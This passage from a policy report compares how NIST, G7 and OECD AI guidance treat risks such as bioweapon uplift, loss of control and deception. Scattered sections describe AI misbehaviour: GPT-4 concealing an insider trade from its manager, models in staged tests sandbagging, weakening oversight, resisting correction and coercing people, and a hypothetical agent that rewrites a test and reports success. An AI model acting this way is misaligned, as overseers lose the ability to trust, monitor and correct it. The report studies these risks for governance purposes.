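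In one case, NIST's final wording is close to a suggestion from MIRI but concerns a different danger. MIRI wanted developers to evaluate regularly whether an AI system could "circumvent security and safety measures". Action MS-2.6-007 in the final profile is to regularly evaluate a system's vulnerability to "possible circumvention of safety measures". MIRI was worried about a model getting round the controls on it, for example by disabling a monitoring program. NIST's action is better suited to jailbreaking, where a user gets round the controls. A company can carry it out thoroughly without learning anything about whether the model itself could get round them.

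### Loss of control and a shortened definition

NIST's footnote takes the category "malfunction" from the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which an international panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in May 2024, two months before the final NIST profile. Under malfunctions, the report discusses products that do not work as they should, bias, and loss of control. NIST put five of its risks under malfunctions, and loss of control is not one of them.

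NIST said that it had derived the categories only "in part" from the interim report, so it did not have to include everything in it. It also made no separate category for other topics the report covered, including labour markets and the concentration of the AI industry in a few companies. The panel reported broad agreement that the general-purpose AI of the time lacked the capabilities to pose a loss-of-control risk, while experts disagreed about the future. This supported leaving loss of control out, because under NIST's rule it was a speculative risk of future systems.

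But the same reasoning would have excluded biological weapons, since NIST also thought some of the capabilities involved were "beyond the reach of existing GAI tools". There was also some evidence of behaviour that could lead to loss of control. In their section on deception, Murray and colleagues referred NIST to a 2023 experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 managed a simulated stock portfolio. Under pressure to perform, the model traded on an insider tip and then usually hid the reason from its manager. The test was staged, and lying about a trade falls far short of escaping human control, but the biology studies were also staged and had found much less.

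NIST also left out part of the definition of a "dual-use foundation model" that it quoted from President Biden's executive order. The quotation, in a footnote, describes a model that is trained on broad data, generally uses self-supervision (learning from data that people have not labelled), has at least tens of billions of parameters and applies to a wide range of contexts. It ends there with a full stop and no mark to show the cut. The shortened definition covers any large general-purpose model, whether or not it is dangerous.

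The order's sentence goes on. The full version appears in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a draft that another part of NIST released on the same day as the profile. To meet the definition, a model must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples:

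- making it substantially easier for non-experts to make or obtain CBRN weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

There is no sign that NIST shortened the definition to avoid mentioning evasion of human control. The cut also removed weapons and cyberattacks, and it probably dates from April or earlier, because GovAI quoted the same shortened version when it commented on the draft. An editor may have wanted a shorter footnote. Still, NIST was writing the profile to carry out Biden's order, which named all three dangers. The profile lists two of them as risks, under CBRN and information security, but leaves out evasion of human control.

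### "Minimal assistance" and what came after

The rule's reliability depends on how well the evidence available at one time predicts the next few years. Biological threats are a good test, because the final profile contains a definite finding about them. NIST described the help language models gave with such threats as "minimal assistance", and concluded that the leading models at the time of the studies did not substantially increase the likelihood of an attack.

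The studies it cited included trials by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND, both from January 2024. OpenAI gave 100 people, half biologists with doctorates and half students, tasks involved in creating a biological threat. Everyone could use the internet, and some also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. RAND had teams plan attacks with and without a language model, and found no significant difference in how viable judges rated the plans. Trials of this size can miss a modest effect, so they are better evidence against a large increase in risk than against a small one.

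A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *NIST Seeks Comments on Draft AI Guidance Documents*, also pointed out that RAND's result applied only to models that people use through the developer's servers. A developer can monitor those users and block them. If the developer publishes the model weights, anyone can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer can no longer see what people ask.

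The evidence on biological risk became much less reassuring in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that leading models were better than experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

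The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a successor to the interim report that NIST had used, drew on this record. It noted that several companies had added safeguards in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices. It also said that practical obstacles might still hold attackers back, though the effect of those obstacles was hard to assess. This evidence does not show that a chatbot has enabled a biological attack, but it does show that within a year of the profile, "minimal assistance" was no longer a reliable summary of what the leading models could do.

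Cyberattack is an easier case for NIST's rule because the evidence came early enough for companies to prepare. In July 2024, NIST already had reports of language models that found software flaws and wrote code to exploit them, so it listed the risk before it became severe. The UK institute's December 2025 report found that models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. The 2026 international report described a competition in which an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software.

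The excluded risks are harder to judge. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Musheno's guide from the think tank CSIS, reports that models in staged tests have hidden their capabilities, weakened oversight, resisted correction and used coercion to reach their goals. It adds that no study has shown a released model to have a lasting objective incompatible with human control. The tests therefore support preparing for such behaviour, but they do not show how often it would occur outside a test.

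NIST has since changed its position in practice. In October 2026, it joined the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, in issuing voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. ("Super intelligence" here means AI. Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) explains that President Trump ordered agencies in September to use the new term.) The guidance covers incidents short of a full loss of control. It came 27 months after the profile, and in the meantime the profile's list of risks did not prompt companies that relied on it to prepare for such incidents.

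### The companion draft on misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute took a different approach to uncertain risks in its draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). It wrote the draft mainly for the companies that first develop a foundation model, and asked them to assess dangers before the model exists. The draft has seven objectives: anticipate misuse, plan for it, prevent theft of the model, measure the risk, manage it before deployment, respond to misuse afterwards, and be open about these steps.

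Suppose a developer is planning a model larger than any it has built. It first lists "threat profiles", each with a type of attacker, a harmful task and the abilities the attacker would need from the model. One profile might cover a person without laboratory training who wants to make a toxin. The developer estimates how much damage that person could do and how much the model would add to the other tools available. It then uses past tests of similar models to predict what the new one will be able to do. If the forecast is uncertain and the risk could be significant, the developer considers measuring the model's abilities periodically during training.

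For each threat profile, the developer also sets a level of risk it considers unacceptable. The institute suggested that developers could share these thresholds with the public or selected outsiders, which goes further than the Generative AI Profile. But the developer still chooses the threshold, and may weigh expected benefits against the risk and adjust the threshold as those benefits grow.

The institute acknowledged how little anyone could measure. Simple tests may suggest a danger that more realistic ones do not confirm. A model that does well on one task may do badly on a similar one, and there were few good ways to tell whether safeguards would work in real conditions. These same weaknesses make an evidence rule attractive. The institute responded by asking for forecasts with stated uncertainty.

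AI 800-1 also leaves out loss of control, because it covers only deliberate misuse by people. It prints the order's full definition, whose last example is evasion of human control, but its own list of dangers changes that example to models that "aid deception and obfuscation", which describes something a person does with a tool. The institute referred readers to NIST's framework and the Generative AI Profile for other risks, but the profile, which NIST published on the same day, does not cover evasion of human control.

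NIST released a second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the executive order behind it. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI development, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The second draft extended the guidance to models that people misuse "indirectly" as well as deliberately, according to TrustThink's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), an entry in an online catalogue of AI guidance. The entry, added in September 2025, still lists the text as a draft, and there is no confirmed final version.

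### A profile from Berkeley

The 2023 framework itself would have let NIST cover the excluded risks. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used its functions and subcategories to write their own profile for general-purpose models. A later edition of the Berkeley profile adds actions from NIST's Generative AI Profile and several risks that NIST had left out.

Most of these are under MAP 5.1, the subcategory in which organisations record how likely and how severe each possible impact is. The Berkeley researchers put manipulation, deception and labour market disruption there. They also included situational awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it, and "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous capabilities. They list sandbagging under GOVERN 2.1 as well, on roles and responsibilities.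 They also warn that developers may be unable to remove a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, which belongs partly to MEASURE 2.7, on security.

NIST's rule relies on tests to show which risks are real, so a model that hides its abilities, or sandbags, would seem safer than it is. A company following NIST's profile might conclude from a low score on a biology test that the model is harmless, while one following Berkeley's would also have to consider whether the model had sandbagged.

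The Berkeley profile has no official status, and listing a risk or precaution in the framework does not make the risk likely or the precaution effective. The profile left some topics for later editions, including AI agents and methods of explaining how large models work. Still, it shows that NIST could have listed these risks, marked the evidence as early or disputed, and let companies decide how much to spend on them.

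### The instruction to remove misinformation, diversity and climate

In July 2025, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* told NIST to remove every mention of misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework, for reasons unrelated to evidence. The instruction appears in a section on free speech and American values, where the White House argues that AI bought by the government should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas".

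By August 2026, 13 months after the instruction, NIST had not finished revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). The framework's page still had the 2023 text, with a notice that a revised version was in progress.

The instruction mentions the framework but not the Generative AI Profile. If NIST extends the instruction to the profile, it will have to reconsider risks that easily met its evidence rule. On misinformation, NIST cited a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that spread online and briefly lowered the stock market. On the environment, it cited an estimate that training one language model can emit as much carbon as 300 round-trip flights between New York and San Francisco. This evidence may be open to argument, but it is not speculation about future systems.

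The same Action Plan prompted NIST to work on AI incidents. In May 2026 it held a workshop with more than 400 participants, and in November it published a report on the results. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or "unintended actions", and NIST plans to update its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents.

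## Which safety concepts entered, and how strongly?

Nine safety concepts, from AI help in making biological weapons to the ability to switch a system off, entered at least two of the three texts, but with very different force. A developer can easily ignore a term in a list of risks, but a recommendation to have a test plan before training starts gives someone a specific task.

A five-step scale makes the difference easier to see:

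- Absent: no wording covers the concept.
- Implied: general wording covers it without mentioning it.
- Named: the text mentions it but attaches no particular step.
- Action: somebody should take a particular step.
- Output: the step leaves something that people can inspect, such as a plan, a log or a mark on a picture.

A document can cover the theft of model weights more or less strongly. A call for "secure" systems implies the risk, and a list of risks that includes theft names it. An instruction to limit who can open the weight files is an action, and a log of everyone who opened them would be an output.

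The scale measures how specific each text is about a concept, judged by its most specific clause. All three texts are voluntary, so a high rating doesn't mean that anyone complies. The ratings also ignore hedges such as "as appropriate", which need separate treatment. The NIST column covers only the Generative AI Profile, not the 2023 framework it builds on.

### The nine concepts compared

| Concept | OECD Principles (2024) | G7 code (2023) | NIST profile (2024) |
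|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN misuse | Implied: "intentional misuse" | Action: test for ways to "lower barriers to entry" | Output: "test plan and response policy" |
| Offensive cyber capability | Implied: "safety and/or security risks" | Action: test for "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | Output: the same plan, for "offensive cyber capabilities" |
| Red-teaming and outside testing | Implied: "test, evaluate, verify and validate" | Output: report "the results of red-teaming" | Output: "verify and document" how results shaped decisions |
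| Security of model weights | Implied: "robust, secure and safe" | Action: "secure environment with limited access" | Action: assess "model theft or exposure of model weights" |
| Incident reporting | Absent (the nearest words are "responses to inquiry") | Output: "documentation of reported incidents" | Output: "minimum set of criteria" for reports |
| Content provenance | Implied: "bolster information integrity" | Output: "identifier of the service or model" | Output: "rate of false positives and false negatives" |
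| Information integrity | Named: "misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI" | Action: test for "facilitation of disinformation" | Output: "deploy and document fact-checking techniques" |
| Risk management across the lifecycle | Action: "systematic risk management approach" | Output: "establish and disclose" policies | Output: "updated hierarchy" of risks |
| Power to override or withdraw | Action: "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned" | Implied: "take appropriate action" | Output: "specific criteria" for deactivation |

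Some of these ratings are debatable. The OECD's rating on model weights depends on the word "secure", and a stricter reader would call the concept absent. The G7's output on incidents is a record that it only encourages companies to keep. But changing a few ratings by one step would not change the overall pattern, in which the OECD has no outputs, the G7 has four and NIST has eight.

A journalist would get more from the G7 code than from the NIST profile, which would be more useful to an auditor with access to a company's files. Under the G7 code, developers publish their red-teaming results and disclose their risk-management policies, and a user with the right tool could read the identifier in a picture. NIST does not suggest publishing any of the eight outputs in its column. Its closest actions are communicating incidents, for example through public databases (GV-2.1-001), and publishing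 monitoring reports (MG-4.2-001), though it links the second only to harmful bias.

The table rates the code as the G7 wrote it in 2023. Since February 2025, developers have been able to answer structured questions on all eleven actions through the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. When a developer takes part, outsiders have more information to check.

### Misuse and the model's own behaviour

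The G7 code and the NIST profile addressed misuse by people more firmly than dangers from a model's own behaviour, while the OECD did the opposite.

The G7 code ties weapons and cyberattacks to testing, and red-teaming to public reports. Its lowest rating is in the last row, on the power to override or withdraw a system, which would matter most if a model misbehaved by itself. Under the code, developers should monitor systems after release and "take appropriate action", which could mean a patch, a warning to users or a full withdrawal. The G7 did include one behaviour of this kind, self-replication, among the risks to consider in testing, giving it the same status as weapons, but didn't specify what to do about a model that shows it.

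The OECD Principles call for action on overriding and decommissioning AI systems, but only imply the risks of weapons and cyberattacks. This difference makes sense because the Principles apply to every AI system. Nearly any operator may need to stop a system that goes wrong, but very few need to worry about weapons such as nerve agents.

NIST's profile has the top rating on both sides, so the table alone cannot settle the question. The two actions have different triggers. The profile's test plan is for two specific dangers, weapons and cyberattacks, but its deactivation criteria list none. NIST leaves the company to fill in those criteria and doesn't suggest including any behaviour by the model itself.

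Part of the explanation is probably that misuse is easier to test, by comparing people who have a model with people who don't. In 2023 and 2024 there was no comparably simple experiment for what a model would do of its own accord. (The concepts that none of the texts took up properly, such as deceptive models, are a separate subject.)

### Broad, frontier-minded or detailed?

The OECD Principles, reputed to be the broadest and vaguest of the three texts, are the vaguest by the table's ratings. They have the lowest rating in eight of the nine rows and rate above the G7 code only on the power to override. They cover less subject matter than the other two texts, which include all nine concepts, because they omit incident reporting. Their breadth is in who and what they apply to, since both a person running a spam filter and a company training a frontier model count as "AI actors".

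The G7 code names the most frontier risks, but NIST also names weapons and cyberattacks, and describes both at greater length. The G7 code leads because it also names self-replication, models that train other models, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city, though it covers these in a few lines of a single list.

*Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop that Google and two American universities held in October 2023. It singles out the G7 code for being specific about who is responsible and what they should do. The code is plainly more specific on these points than the OECD Principles, but it would be harder to say that it is more specific than the NIST profile, which came out two months after the paper.

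NIST offers the most actions, 212 against the G7's eleven, but its guidance on model weights is weaker than the G7's, even though the two texts have the same rating there. The G7 tells developers to store weights securely, restrict access and watch for insider threats. NIST suggests assessing how likely theft is and how severe it would be (MS-2.7-001). It also suggests policies on "data redundancy, including model weights" (GV-6.2-005), which in practice means backups. These help developers recover lost weights but create more copies to protect.

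NIST's 2023 AI framework had the same gap. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) compared the promises American companies had made to the White House with the framework's subcategories. It found no subcategory that matched the promised cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards, and pointed to NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework instead.

The G7 code links red-teaming to deployment slightly more than the White House commitments did. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* observes that those commitments covered red-teaming at length without tying the results to any decision about deployment. A company could keep such a promise by testing thoroughly and then releasing the model whatever it found. The G7's transparency reports cover red-teaming done to judge a model's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage", which implies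 that a model could be found unfit.

NIST explicitly linked testing to release decisions. It says companies should give test results to the people who can approve a release (MS-2.3-003) and document how the results of structured feedback exercises, which NIST defines to include red-teaming, were used in the "go" or "no-go" decision (MS-4.2-005). Under this guidance, a manager who releases a model after a bad result would have to leave a written record of having known about it.

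### A model that can help grow a pathogen

Suppose a developer is a month away from releasing a new model. It asks 40 people with no biology training to complete harmless practice versions of the lab steps for growing a dangerous virus. Twenty have only the internet, and two of them succeed. The other 20 also have the model, and 11 succeed. What should the developer do?

Under the OECD Principles, AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" under foreseeable misuse. Misuse is foreseeable here because volunteers rehearsed it in the developer's own study. Developers and operators should also have safeguards against intentional misuse, manage risks at each phase of the system's life, and keep records that allow them to answer questions later. Releasing the model unchanged seems hard to reconcile with these requirements. But the Principles do not mention the decision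 to release, and they do not ask the developer to tell anyone about the study's result. They also do not tell developers to run such a study.

The G7 code applies more directly because it addresses developers. They should put "appropriate mitigation" in place for the risks that testing reveals, and document what they did. They should also guard the model's weights, which matters a great deal because a thief could run the model without the developer's filters. They should share information about dangerous capabilities with other organisations, and with public authorities "as appropriate". If the model goes on sale, the developer should publish a report that includes its red-teaming results.

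The G7 code's closest equivalent to an instruction not to release a model is its sentence against deployment that poses "substantial risks". A developer that considers the result of its own study a substantial risk and releases the model anyway has broken the code. However, the sentence rules out certain ways of deploying a model, so the developer could still release it in a different way, for instance only to vetted biologists.

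Before development, a developer using the NIST profile would ideally have written a response policy for such a result and set a minimum threshold for release. It would then pass the result to whoever approves releases and bring in national security professionals. If the risk exceeds the company's tolerance, NIST suggests that it "mitigate, transfer, or avoid" the risk (MG-1.3-001). Transferring a risk normally means paying someone else, such as an insurer, to bear the cost, but in an epidemic this would not spare people the disease.

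In the profile, NIST prints outcomes from the 2023 framework above the suggested actions. One of these outcomes, MEASURE 2.6, is close to a condition for release: the system to be deployed "is demonstrated to be safe", and its remaining risk does not exceed the organisation's tolerance. The profile's own actions suggest only a plan for halting, and the instruction to halt appears only in the framework. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on risk management for high-risk AI, strongly endorses that instruction.

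So none of the three texts prohibits a developer with this result from releasing the model. The G7 code and the older NIST framework come close, but only once the developer has decided that the risk is "substantial" or "unacceptable".

The decision is harder a few weeks later, when the developer has added a filter and repeated the study, and five of the 20 people with the model now succeed. The OECD's test would be whether the remaining risk is "unreasonable", the G7's whether it is "substantial", and NIST's whether it exceeds the organisation's own tolerance. "Unreasonable" can at least be judged against what a careful outsider would accept, as in product liability. NIST's text is the most detailed of the three, but its standard is the most subjective because each organisation sets its own tolerance.

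NIST's threshold for release partly makes up for this. If the company set its limit at three novices in 20, a result of five would exceed it. Neither the OECD nor the G7 suggests a step that would commit a developer to such a limit.

### What the hedges change

Under the OECD's override clause, mechanisms "should be in place, as appropriate", to stop or repair harmful systems. "As appropriate" could mean that every system needs a mechanism and the operator chooses a suitable one, or that the operator first decides whether the system needs one at all. On the second, looser reading, a company with no off switch can answer that it considered one and found it inappropriate. A critic alleging a breach then has to show that the company's judgement was wrong, usually without access to the information behind it.

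"Where technically feasible" leaves developers less discretion because it depends on the state of technology, which outsiders can examine. Once several companies reliably mark the images their models produce, another can hardly claim that this is impossible. The condition also gets stricter as the technology improves, without any amendment to the text. It excuses developers where the tools don't work, and there was reason to allow for that. Christodorescu and colleagues warned that research was not yet supplying the technical capabilities that regulators' plans assumed, and their workshop discussed the limits of detecting AI-generated content.

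Ministers added a hedge to the OECD's information-integrity clause that the OECD report had not proposed, as they did with the override clause. The G7 used both hedges in its action on provenance. The heading includes "where technically feasible", but the paragraph below it includes "where appropriate and technically feasible", so a developer with a working watermark can still decide that using it would not be appropriate.

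Some qualifiers strengthen a clause. Under the G7 code, organisations should act in a manner "commensurate to the risks", and several of the OECD's duties should be "consistent with the state of the art". Both phrases raise the standard for the developer in the pathogen case, because a dangerous model calls for more testing and better security than a harmless one, and last year's best filter may no longer be good enough. GovAI likewise advised NIST to match the burden of risk management to a system's impact, while warning that some foundation models might pose severe risks to society.

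The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur 14 times in the G7 code. They are much rarer in NIST's suggested actions, most of which are worded as orders ("Establish", "Verify", "Document"). This wording does not make the NIST profile stricter, because NIST put its main qualification at the start, where it leaves each organisation to work out which actions apply to it. NIST then had less need to qualify each action.

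Although companies can ignore a voluntary text, its hedges matter once somebody else, such as a state legislature, relies on it. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) reports that Colorado's original AI Act recognised NIST's framework as a basis for an affirmative defence, so a company accused of breaking the law could point to its use of the framework. Phrases that leave decisions to the company's own judgement help it in that position, because they make it easier to show that it followed the text. The state repealed and replaced the Act in 2026.

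The hedges are defensible. The OECD says it wanted a standard "flexible enough to stand the test of time", and the Principles have to suit 47 adherents with different legal systems and uses ranging from hospitals to search engines. A rule that every AI system must have an override mechanism would apply even to a phone's spell-checker. NIST's framework also has to work for small models that could do little harm, as *Affirmative safety* notes. Without hedges, the drafters would have had to choose between duties mild enough to suit everybody and a text that many governments and firms would have refused to accept.

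This argument works well for the OECD, whose text covers every kind of AI, but less well for the G7, which had already limited its code to the most advanced systems.

A flexible clause can also let others check how a company used it. Under NIST's action MS-1.1-009, a company keeps track of risks it cannot measure in numbers and documents "why some risks cannot be measured". The drafters could have attached the same condition to "as appropriate", so that a developer who decides a clause does not suit its system writes down the reason. The maker of the spell-checker would need one sentence, while the developer of the pathogen model would have to explain, in a document that colleagues or a court might read later, why it thought an override mechanism or a call to the authorities was not appropriate.

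## What happened to loss of control, deception and alignment?

Neither the OECD Principles nor the G7 code mentions loss of control, misaligned goals or AI systems that deceive people, and none of these is among NIST's twelve risks. Governments knew about these issues, though. Within days of publishing the code, all seven G7 members endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to problems of control and to "alignment with human intent".

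### What a search of the texts finds

The table shows the closest wording in each text to six ideas from AI safety research.

| Idea | OECD Principles (2024) | G7 code (2023) | NIST's twelve risks (2024) | Bletchley Declaration (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Nearest: "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned" | Nearest: "self-replicating" models | Absent | "Unintended issues of control" |
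| Deception by a system | Absent | Absent | Nearest: false content that may deceive users | Nearest: "deceptive content" |
| Misaligned goals | Nearest: "undesired behaviour" | Nearest: "unintended capabilities" | Absent | "Alignment with human intent" |
| Threshold that triggers a pause | Absent | Nearest: "fitness for moving beyond the development stage" | Absent here, though some suggested actions come close | Absent |
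| Catastrophe | Nearest: "undue harm" | Nearest: harm to "an entire city" | Nearest: CBRN weapons | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Extinction | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The G7 code uses the word "control" only for machinery and computer security. It says that a model might have the "capacity to control physical systems" and that developers should have access controls. The code does not mention human oversight, although it builds on the OECD Principles, which had listed "human determination" as a safeguard since 2019.

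Under the code's fourth action, developers share information on "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards". The G7 almost certainly meant jailbreaking and similar attacks, rather than a model escaping its restrictions as the phrase might suggest, because the OECD uses "AI actors" to mean people and organisations.

NIST comes closest to addressing deception when it describes confabulation, which includes a model falsely claiming to be human. But NIST treats confabulation as a by-product of how models work, while safety researchers also worry about models that give false information because it helps them reach a goal. For example, an AI agent that cannot fix a bug might rewrite the test that detects it and report success. A company looking for confabulation would check the report for factual errors and might catch this one, but it would have no particular reason to test whether the agent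 behaves differently when nobody is monitoring it.

NIST's April 2024 draft had gone further, with a definition that covered both misaligned goals and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems" before NIST cut it back, according to *NIST AI RMF Generative AI Use Case Profiles*, a summary by Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software. The word "aligned" appears in the final profile's introduction, but there it describes companies managing risk in a way that is "well-aligned with their goals".

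The non-profit MIRI asked NIST to treat misalignment as a separate risk, but defined it very broadly. According to MIRI's *Comments on NIST AI RMF* (2024), misalignment risks arise when a system's "objectives, actions, or behaviors" do not match human values, intentions or expectations. Taken literally, this includes a chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours for a museum, because its makers expected it to give the right ones. NIST would have had to narrow the definition before anyone could use it, but the case for a separate category did not depend on that wording. MIRI (2024) also pointed out that companies have strong economic reasons to build systems that plan further ahead and act more independently, which makes them harder to oversee. Companies have since built such systems and sell them as AI agents.

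### What governments agreed at Bletchley

The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). The countries included China, India, Saudi Arabia and all G7 members.

According to the declaration, substantial risks may come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second kind of risk can arise without a malicious user. For example, a model might disable its own monitoring software while doing routine work for an honest company. A developer who lists only misuse risks would miss this.

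The governments also said they were concerned because nobody fully understands what the most capable models can do, so their abilities are hard to predict. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional.

The declaration mentions control a second time when it encourages developers to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". This is close to the G7 code's fifth action, under which organisations disclose their risk-management policies. The G7 could have named control there without creating a new duty.

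However, the declaration is weak in other ways. In its wording, the risks "may" arise from "potential" misuse or problems of control, and developers owe only "context-appropriate" transparency. It contains no test, limit or deadline for developers. It uses "deceptive" only to describe content. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum rated the wording "maybe B+" in a post titled *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* and noted that it does not mention an AI takeover or human extinction.

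Christodorescu and colleagues, who also discuss the G7 code, think the declaration stands out for highlighting frontier risks, including people's lack of understanding and control of AI systems. The declaration identifies loss of control as a problem, but most of the relevant procedures for developers, such as testing and reporting, are in the code.

### Why the words are missing

No known public record shows who proposed or resisted these terms in the G7 or OECD negotiations, so most explanations rest on inference. The best-documented explanation is doubt about the evidence, but this holds only for NIST, which excluded "speculative risks" as a rule and referred to "the generally immature state of the science of AI measurement and safety". For the OECD, the only support for this explanation is the website post about "tangible" risks, which reflects only its authors' opinions. The G7 gave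 no reason.

A framework can list a risk as uncertain without prescribing a measure, and the danger of acting early comes mainly from prescribing one. That danger is still a respectable argument for waiting. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

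The next best-documented explanation is a division of labour. President Biden's 2023 order made guidelines for dual-use foundation models a separate task from the profile. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's second draft on misuse cites a later presidential memorandum that directed the institute to issue guidance on testing those models and managing their risks. NIST staff could reasonably have expected their colleagues at the institute to deal with the most capable systems.

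The Bletchley summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*, whose advisory panel includes nominees from the OECD and the EU. The 2026 edition has a section on loss of control. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI, dropping issues such as bias, privacy and copyright that the previous edition had covered. They want the report to complement work on broader concerns, including a UN scientific panel's work. The division of labour is clear, but they described it two years after the G7 and OECD texts, so it is weak evidence of what the drafters of those texts had in mind.

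Two facts count against this explanation. First, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft covered only deliberate misuse by people, so neither of the two American documents covered loss of control. Second, the governments at Bletchley resolved to address frontier risks "through existing international fora" as well as through summits and safety institutes, and mentioned "common principles and codes of conduct" as a way to co-operate. The OECD Principles and the G7 code fit that description well.

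Consensus drafting, which lets a single reluctant government keep a phrase out, is a common explanation for vague international texts but a weak one for the G7 code, because all seven governments accepted "issues of control" in the Bletchley Declaration the same week. The OECD had many more countries to satisfy, but 19 of the 46 adherents at the time had endorsed the declaration in their own name, and another 18 belonged to the EU, which had also endorsed it. Only nine, including Mexico, Norway and Egypt, had no part in it.

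Governments may still have been more wary of the word "control" in the OECD Principles than in a summit declaration. A declaration gets attention only briefly, while the Principles stay in force for years, and lawmakers had already copied the OECD's definition of an AI system into binding law. This is a guess about motives, but it fits the OECD's decision to mention humans losing control in its report and leave it out of the clause.

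Officials may also have used the word "alignment" to mean respect for human rights. In its 2024 report, the OECD describes national efforts at "values-alignment by promoting human rights and human-centred values". Its examples include a French policy framework for facial recognition and a requirement that Dutch public authorities assess effects on fundamental rights before using algorithms. These measures align organisations with human rights but do not address whether a trained model pursues the goals its developers intended. Government delegates who told the OECD that alignment was a priority could have believed that the Principles already covered it.

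Some people feared that talk of future catastrophe would draw attention away from harm that AI was already doing. Just before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. No drafter is on record as having left out loss of control because of this fear. The Bletchley governments responded by including both current harms and future risks. Before turning to frontier models, they listed human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and other issues and called all of them "critically important". The G7 code also puts weapons and bias in the same list.

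Of the possible explanations for how the documents treated loss of control, industry influence has the least support. Most of the G7's frontier risks came from promises that AI companies had made to the White House. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Companies that wanted to keep the subject out of official documents would be unlikely to publicize it.

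The argument is stronger for thresholds, because a limit set by governments could stop a company from releasing a product. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, so at least one leading company accepted the principle. But Anthropic set those limits itself, and companies had an obvious interest in keeping that power. All three official texts left it with them. Companies therefore had a motive, but no document shows that they lobbied for this result.

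For the G7 code, another possible explanation is that loss of control was never in the draft, so nobody had to remove it. The White House list that the drafters built on had no item on control broader than self-replication, and the main concerns in the G7's own survey were about other risks. This is also an inference, but it fits the close match between the list and the code, and it doesn't depend on any disagreement or hidden motive.

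### What rights advocates found missing

Safety researchers searched these documents for their main concern and did not find it, and explicit references to gender are also rare. Cupać (2025), in *The Gender Code*, examined international AI documents for such references and for broader ideas, such as fairness, that could cover gender. Neither the G7 code nor the accompanying guiding principles mention gender. The OECD Principles mention it once, in a list of inequalities that AI should help to reduce.

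Cupać accepts that the G7's language on bias and discrimination can cover gender, but objects that readers have to infer this. One of her examples is an experimental hiring tool that Amazon abandoned in 2018. The company had trained it on past hiring data, mostly about men, and it marked down CVs that mentioned women's organisations. A developer following the G7 code should test for "harmful bias" and might well catch this. But the code does not specify which groups to compare, so a developer could test for differences between nationalities, find none and report that it had dealt with bias.

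She also points out that the code does not explicitly call for diverse AI development teams. It calls for "diverse internal and independent external testing measures", but "diverse" there describes the tests, not the people who design them. By her figures, women make up 22 percent of the AI workforce worldwide. Developers decide which data to use and how to label it, so she expects a narrow group to overlook problems that others would notice.

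There are other gaps of this kind. The G7 code does not mention race, disability or labour rights.

Governments had already agreed on the words that Cupać found missing in UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which has a policy chapter on gender. She also criticises the "risk-based" approach, which most of these documents share, for favouring separate, countable harms over broader patterns of discrimination. MIRI had a similar worry about risks that companies cannot measure.

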